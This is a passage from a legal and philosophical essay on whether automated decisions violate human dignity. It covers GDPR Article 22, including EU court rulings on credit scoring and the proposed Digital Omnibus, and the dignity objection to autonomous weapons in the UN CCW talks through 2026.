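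The claim about machine judgment is the most radical. The commentator Martini writes that letting machines decide about people would in principle contradict the legal order's ideas of dignity and autonomy. Hartmann and Kriebel cite his remark alongside the sentence from the 1969 microcensus decision about treating people as mere objects, then look to Kant for an argument. For Kant, duty rests on a relationship between rational beings, each of whom must be able to regard their will as making law. Machines are not ends in themselves and so cannot make norms. On this argument, their decisions are legally inadmissible because machines have no dignity.

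Hartmann and Kriebel themselves conclude that automated decisions always violate basic conceptions of law and may also violate the dignity of the person concerned. If so, the object formula adds little to this argument, because it describes a wrong done to a person. Another difficulty is that Kant's argument is about making laws, whereas a tax computer applies a law that Parliament has made. The old reply about traffic lights, that the norm comes from people, works here too. It fails only where people have not fixed how the machine will decide.

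### Exceptions and absolute protection

The exceptions in Article 22 create the main difficulty for all three claims. If every solely automated decision violated dignity, no contract, statute or consent could justify one. The problem arises in EU law as well as German law, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also declares dignity inviolable. Either the EU legislature has permitted violations of dignity in three kinds of case, or an automated decision is not a violation in itself.

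Supporters of the dignity reading can point to the safeguards, since someone who can contest a decision before a human still has a say. The dissenters in the 1970 wiretapping case similarly thought that citizens remain subjects as long as they can defend themselves in court. This reply works for the claim about influence and, if the reviewer takes responsibility for the result, for the claim about answerability. It fails for the claim about machine judgment, because the machine judges the person before anyone reviews the case, and many people never ask for a review.

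German tax law provides an example of Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. Britz explains that tax offices may assess taxes entirely by computer, without an official checking how the program applied the law. The tax return must contain a field where taxpayers can describe anything they think requires an official to handle the case, and an official must then do so. A second program searches the returns for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to staff. Both mechanisms address the rigidity of automated decisions, which was also the old complaint about traffic lights. Under Germany's general law on administrative procedure, full automation is possible only where the authority has no discretion and no margin of judgment.

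Britz remarks that lawyers today tend no longer to see a dignity problem in fully automated decisions. She takes more seriously the objection that they lack democratic legitimacy. Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people, and a chain of legitimacy runs from elections through Parliament and the government to the official who decides a case and must follow instructions. If a machine decides instead, the chain seems to break. Britz answers that the decision still belongs to the officials as long as people have fully determined in advance how the software will decide every case. Learning systems that change their own decision rules fail this condition, so in her view the state may use them to select cases for human attention but not to make final legal decisions.

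Her argument sets a clearer limit than the object formula does, and that limit depends on a property of the software that experts can examine. But her argument applies only to the state. A bank needs no democratic mandate to refuse a loan, so anyone who objects to automated decisions by private companies needs another reason.

The dignity objection to automated decisions can also apply to human officials. Suppose a clerk adds up points from a form, compares the total with a table and rejects the applicant without reading the accompanying letter. The applicant has no more influence over the decision than if a computer had made it, and may get a worse explanation. If the wrong is treating people as files, bureaucracies committed it long before they had computers, and Article 22 does not cover the clerk. One can reply that the clerk could have read the letter and been moved by it, whereas the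 program could not. But then dignity would depend on whether an official could understand the applicant, even if no official ever tries to, and that possibility does little for an applicant whose letter goes unread.

The best defence of Article 22 is that it guards against risks to dignity, much as a speed limit protects life although most speeding drivers kill nobody. This defence does not require every solely automated decision to violate dignity. Automated systems can process millions of people without anyone noticing those whom the rules do not fit, and a legislature may act before a person has lost every means of being heard. The exceptions in Article 22 then make sense, because the legislature can relax a precaution where other safeguards keep the risk low. But the defence depends on evidence about how machines and officials behave in practice. It also leaves Article 22 without absolute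 protection, so a later legislature may weigh it against cost and convenience.

### A loan refused on a credit score

Suppose Anna applies online for a loan of €10,000. A credit agency uses her data to calculate a 91 per cent probability that she will repay, but the bank requires 95 per cent. The agency expects 91 of 100 applicants with the same data to repay and nine to default. The bank refuses all 100 because it cannot tell which nine will default.

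The third part of Dürig's formula, the "replaceable quantity", fits Anna almost literally, since any applicant with her data would get the same score. But being replaceable does not by itself degrade her, just as it does not degrade taxpayers. If the bank knows nothing else about the 100 applicants, equal treatment even requires it to treat them alike. Anna has a better complaint, which is that the bank might have learned something else about her if it had asked.

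A court applying Article 22 first has to determine who made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

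If low scores almost always lead to refusals, the agency has therefore made a solely automated decision about Anna, even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. In the SCHUFA case, the Court asked the administrative court in Wiesbaden to examine whether the German provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, which that court seriously doubted.

Anna can also demand an explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for instance, tell her how far different data would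 have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs its interests against hers.

Anna might thus learn that a permanent job would have raised her score to 96 per cent. If she has just signed a permanent contract, she can report this, contest the refusal and, where the exception for contracts or consent applies, ask for a human to intervene, though she may still not get the loan. Britz made a related point about radar speed checks, arguing that people who don't know the reasoning behind a decision can hardly challenge it in court.

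The Court of Justice based both rulings on the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR, not on dignity. In SCHUFA it described that purpose as protection against the particular risks of automated processing. In Dun & Bradstreet it balanced data protection against trade secrets, which a court applying absolute protection could not do. In substance, both rulings support the claim about influence, because they help people understand and contest decisions, but they do not support the claim that a machine may never judge a human being.

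### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that would reword Article 22. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The exceptions would stay broadly the same, but an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

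AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions easier, when they are now generally banned. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the looser necessity test in particular. It warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

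The change to the test of necessity matters more than the change from a prohibition with exceptions to a list of permitted cases, since a decision outside the list would remain unlawful. Today, Anna's bank could hardly show that it needs a computer to decide on her loan if its branch staff decide on similar ones. Under the Commission's text, staff making such decisions would no longer count against the bank, so her protection would depend mostly on the right to human intervention. If Article 22 is a precaution, dignity does not forbid this change as long as a person really reviews the decision. If an employee merely confirmed the score, the problem that the Commission described in 1992 would return.

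Member state governments resisted the rewording. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the revised compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. But the compromise moved the Commission's looser idea of necessity into recital 38. Recitals, which form a law's explanatory preamble, guide courts in interpreting the law but cannot override its articles. A bank could therefore still cite the recital in Anna's case, but with less certainty of success.

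The European Parliament's committees for civil liberties and industry published a joint draft report in June that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations with Parliament can begin only when Parliament has adopted its position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date became less certain in December, when the Swedish employers' organisation reported in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of disputes within its largest group, the European People's Party. Until both institutions agree on a text, Article 22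 continues to apply in its 2018 wording, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

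## Dignity arguments against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few already exist, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly argued that software cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Better software would weaken that objection but not the objection from dignity, which is that a machine should not kill a human being even if it picks a lawful target.

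### Versions of the argument

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, collects the main dignity arguments against these weapons. Johnson and Axinn (2013) give the shortest, arguing that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill treats a rational being as an object, and that a machine cannot be moral because it only follows its programmers' values. But if the machine only follows those values, people have made the decision, as German jurists once replied about traffic lights.

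Asaro (2012) argues from the law of war. Under Red Cross guidelines, a civilian who joins in the fighting becomes a lawful target only if his actions are harmful enough, cause the harm directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess. Asaro infers that the law presupposes human combatants and wants states to add an explicit principle that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgment.

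Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the dignity objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He argued that even a weapon that complied perfectly with the law of war would reduce its target to "an object that has to be destroyed". In his view, the killing is arbitrary because nobody deliberates about the person, who also cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns added that citizens lose dignity too when machines kill in their name, because they give up the chance to act as moral persons.

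Ulgen (2016) argues from Kant that autonomous weapons treat people as disposable objects instead of ends with intrinsic value, and that they deny human equality because one side takes no physical risk. She also mentions the burns that Hellfire missiles cause and the stress of living under constant threat. These are serious complaints, but a remote drone pilot who fires a Hellfire missile causes the same burns and takes no more risk than the owner of an autonomous weapon.

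In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. They argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point in a process that involves no understanding of what it means to take a life. If campaigners stress only the danger to civilians, they imply that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers.

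A 2018 report for Germany's Böll Foundation by Amoroso and colleagues separates two ideas that critics of autonomous weapons often combine. One is the killer's duty to base the killing on human judgment, as Asaro demands. The other is the victim's right not to die by a process that leaves no room for an appeal to humanity. Dürig's formula can support only the victim's right, because it concerns whether someone has degraded a concrete person, not what killing by machine does to the army or society responsible for it.

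### Kant, the African Charter and the Basic Law

Most of this literature starts from sources other than German law. According to Sharkey, Ulgen argues from Kant, as Heyns mostly did in 2013 and 2016. In 2017 Heyns turned to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and drew from it a right to a dignified life. Johnson and Axinn's phrase about treating a rational being as an object is also close to Kant. Bhuta and colleagues (2016) rely on human rights law and the law of war. They argue that machine decisions about life and death compromise each individual's value "as a subject of law". This value closely resembles what the Federal Constitutional Court calls subject quality.

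Rosert and Sauer come closest to the German formula. They cite Article 1(1) of the Basic Law and write that it prohibits treating humans as objects or as means to an end. This prohibition is Dürig's interpretation of the article, which does not contain those words. Rosert and Sauer mention neither Dürig nor the 2006 ruling, and they omit the limiting word "mere".

### The 2006 ruling as a precedent

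The 2006 ruling is a less useful precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons than it appears, because the Court's reasoning depended on several facts about hijacked aircraft, and most of those facts are absent in war.

The passengers were innocent, and the state owed them protection. An autonomous weapon's usual target is an enemy soldier, whom the law of war allows the other side to kill. Civilians are more like the passengers, but the law already forbids deliberate attacks on them with any weapon. That leaves civilians who die as a foreseen side effect of an attack on a military target. If the ruling covered them, it would forbid much of modern warfare, whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

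The Court also objected that the state would use the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others. An army kills an enemy soldier to stop him from fighting, and it would gain as much if he surrendered, so it treats him as an obstacle rather than a means. That may be bad enough, but it is equally true whether he is killed by a soldier with a rifle or by an autonomous weapon.

The Court limited its reasoning to deployments outside a state of war, so the ruling is more relevant to policing than to battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) expects the technology to spread to policing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on these weapons, it warns that security forces could use them for law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. If German police used a drone to stop an attacker,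 knowing that it would also kill bystanders, the facts would be close to those of the 2006 case. Even then, the objection under the ruling would be to the killing of the bystanders, not to the drone's autonomy.

The most useful part of the ruling for opponents is the passage on aircraft that carry only attackers. The Court reasoned that these attackers remain subjects because they answer for their own decisions and can still turn away. A soldier has less choice, especially if he was conscripted, but he can surrender, and the law then protects him. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender takes this choice away, and so removes the Court's reason for thinking that the state still treats an attacker as a subject. This argument has a basis in the judgment, but it would not apply to a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender.

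The greatest difficulty for the analogy is that section 14(3) required a human decision, by the defence minister or a deputy, and the court still found that it violated the passengers' dignity. The wrong lay in what the statute allowed the state to do to them, and it would have been the same if a computer had given the order. The ruling therefore shows that a human decision is not sufficient to respect dignity, but it doesn't show that one is necessary.

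Opponents of autonomous weapons who rely on the ruling have to add the premise that killing a person denies their status as a subject if no human has judged that this particular person should be attacked, even if the killing is otherwise lawful. Neither Dürig's formula nor the ruling contains this premise, so opponents have to defend it separately. The best way to test it is to compare weapons.

### A sensor profile and an artillery shell

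Suppose a soldier named Marek is guarding a bridge. An enemy commander releases a flying munition over the valley and sets it to attack, for the next two hours, any human figure carrying a rifle. After 90 minutes, its sensors match Marek to the profile, and it kills him.

This munition would count as autonomous under the definition that states worked out in the UN talks. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained the definition on the last day of the experts' final session in September 2026. He distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have picked out themselves and a class of targets within which the system chooses. The definition still covers a weapon that chooses within a class.

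Now suppose an artillery officer learns that enemy troops are holding the bridge and fires at it. The shell lands 40 seconds later and kills Marek. The officer has never seen him and doesn't know he exists.

In both cases Marek is a replaceable quantity, since any other soldier in his place on the bridge would have died. He can't appeal for mercy to either the shell or the munition. The officer judged that the troops on the bridge were a lawful target, and the commander judged that armed people in the valley would be one. Nobody judged that Marek in particular should die, so the premise, taken literally, implies that using the artillery shell was wrong too.

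A defender can weaken the premise and require only that a human being judge the actual situation in which the person dies. The officer does this, using information that may be a few minutes old, whereas the commander judges in advance a type of situation that may not arise. This matters if Marek decides, an hour after the launch, to walk towards the enemy with his hands up and his rifle on his back. The munition may still match him to its profile. A person watching through its camera could have called off the attack, though nobody could have stopped the shell during its 40 seconds in the air.

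The weaker premise gives a plausible reason to treat the two weapons differently, but the difference is one of degree and depends on how long the weapon operates, how much can change in that time and whether anyone can still intervene. A weapon that spent two minutes over the bridge would be much closer to the artillery shell than one that spent two hours over the valley. An anti-personnel mine is worse than either because it can stay active for years and explodes under anyone who steps on it. A doctrine of absolute protection requires a sharp line between violation and non-violation, which these cases do not provide.

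### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that other weapons, such as artillery, are no more respectful of dignity. Saxton (2016) points out that war generally compromises dignity, because armies sacrifice people for military objectives. Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but concludes that they are not unique in offending dignity and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

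Rosert and Sauer reply to a blunter form of this objection, that the dead are dead whoever killed them. They quote Asaro's later view that deaths without an intentional and meaningful decision to use violence are "meaningless and arbitrary". They also argue that a society in which no soldier bears the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. The point about society is the stronger of the two, but it concerns the people who send the machine, whereas the object formula requires a degraded victim. Someone did decide to release the munition over Marek's valley, so the complaint about arbitrariness has to be that this decision was too general or too early, which is again a difference of degree.

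Birnbacher (2016), whom Sharkey describes as the main critic, objects to the inflated use of the word "dignity". In his view, dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and implies a short list of basic rights, including the right not to be treated merely as a means, that is, without consent and with severe harm or the risk of it. He argues that autonomous weapons might violate the dignity of civilians, who cannot leave the war zone and may live in a dread he compares to torture. He excludes soldiers because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

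Dürig would have agreed that dignity belongs to the concrete person. A reviewer of Sharkey's article answered that each decision left to a machine may violate the dignity of the individual it kills, so one can make the argument without mentioning the species. Birnbacher's exclusion of soldiers is harder to accept, because many conscripts cannot opt out, and for Dürig consent would make no difference. Rosert and Sauer insist that soldiers have dignity too. Birnbacher's point about dread isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since, as Sharkey notes, remotely piloted drones can cause the same fear.

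Another objection is that machines might spare more civilians, because they don't panic or need to shoot first to save themselves. Russia argued similarly in September 2026, telling other governments that autonomous weapons already had big advantages for reducing harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Suppose that 100 attacks would kill 50 civilians if people chose the targets and 30 if machines did. If machine killing violates the dignity of enemy soldiers, and dignity has absolute protection, an army must have people choose the targets, even though 20 more civilians would die.

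The ICRC disputes the facts behind such calculations. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2019 that machines with human-like judgment on the battlefield were unlikely but not impossible, and they count it as a strength of the dignity argument that it would still hold if such machines were developed. Their position is consistent, but it obliges them to accept the 20 deaths in the example. The ICRC avoids that conclusion as long as its assessment of the technology remains correct.

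Pop (2018), writing on an ICRC blog, argues that opponents of autonomous weapons have not explained why a machine's decision violates dignity. If dignity lies in human autonomy, any force that interferes with a person's choices offends it. If dignity is a high rank that everyone shares, being killed by a lesser entity might be an insult, but she notes that opponents don't make this argument. Since dignity has no agreed meaning, she would leave it out of the debate.

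Rosert and Sauer respond that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This answers Pop if dignity is one consideration among others, but it is less convincing if dignity is absolute. A mistake about what proportionality means affects how a commander weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage, while a mistake about what an absolute prohibition means makes a whole class of weapons lawful or unlawful.

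### Dignity at the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

Campaigners raised dignity early in these talks. In a 2014 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty argued that an inanimate machine could not truly respect the value of a life or grasp the significance of its loss. The German public was receptive to this idea, and Rosert and Sauer cite a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent opposed letting artificial intelligence control weapons in war. Germany's coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and called for an international ban. Their wording does not rule out weapons that a human controls to some degree.

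Dignity rarely appears in the diplomatic texts. Rosert and Sauer found no reference to it in the ten guiding principles that government experts drew up in 2018. The experts' later draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), doesn't contain the word either. It mentions "due regard for ethical considerations" and repeats the Martens clause, an old provision that protects people in war through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Bhuta and colleagues trace dignity to this clause, but Rosert and Sauer warn that the clause is controversial.

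The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and gives compliance with international law as the reason. This makes human control a way of hitting lawful targets, so the case for it would weaken if a machine complied better without it. Under the dignity argument, by contrast, the victim is owed a human decision. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated a narrow reading of the references to control in September 2026, understanding them as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

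In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ban would outlaw the munition that killed Marek. The ICRC also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time the weapon strikes. It based its case on the law of war, human rights law and the danger that such weapons will spread to criminals and armed groups, and did not use the word "dignity". A state can therefore support the ban that dignity advocates want without accepting their premise.

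The ICRC uses more moral language in public. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported that on 25 August the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. They called for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it to the committee preparing the November review conference, he listed a definition, the application of the law of war, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not mention dignity. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions.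 Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last days from a treaty supporter's point of view. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on such a protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the final day, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether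 it will be legally binding.

Losing "prohibitions" matters more to the dignity argument than losing "negotiate". States can agree to require degrees of human control through limits on time, area and types of target, and such limits would address much of the concern about Marek's case. But anyone who holds that killing by machine always violates dignity needs a prohibition. Rosert and Sauer foresaw in 2019 that the process might leave the CCW, as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had done. They advised campaigners to return to the dignity argument if it did, because dignity carries more weight in forums such as the UN General Assembly. Løvold now expects that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Those states could adopt a prohibition without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia.
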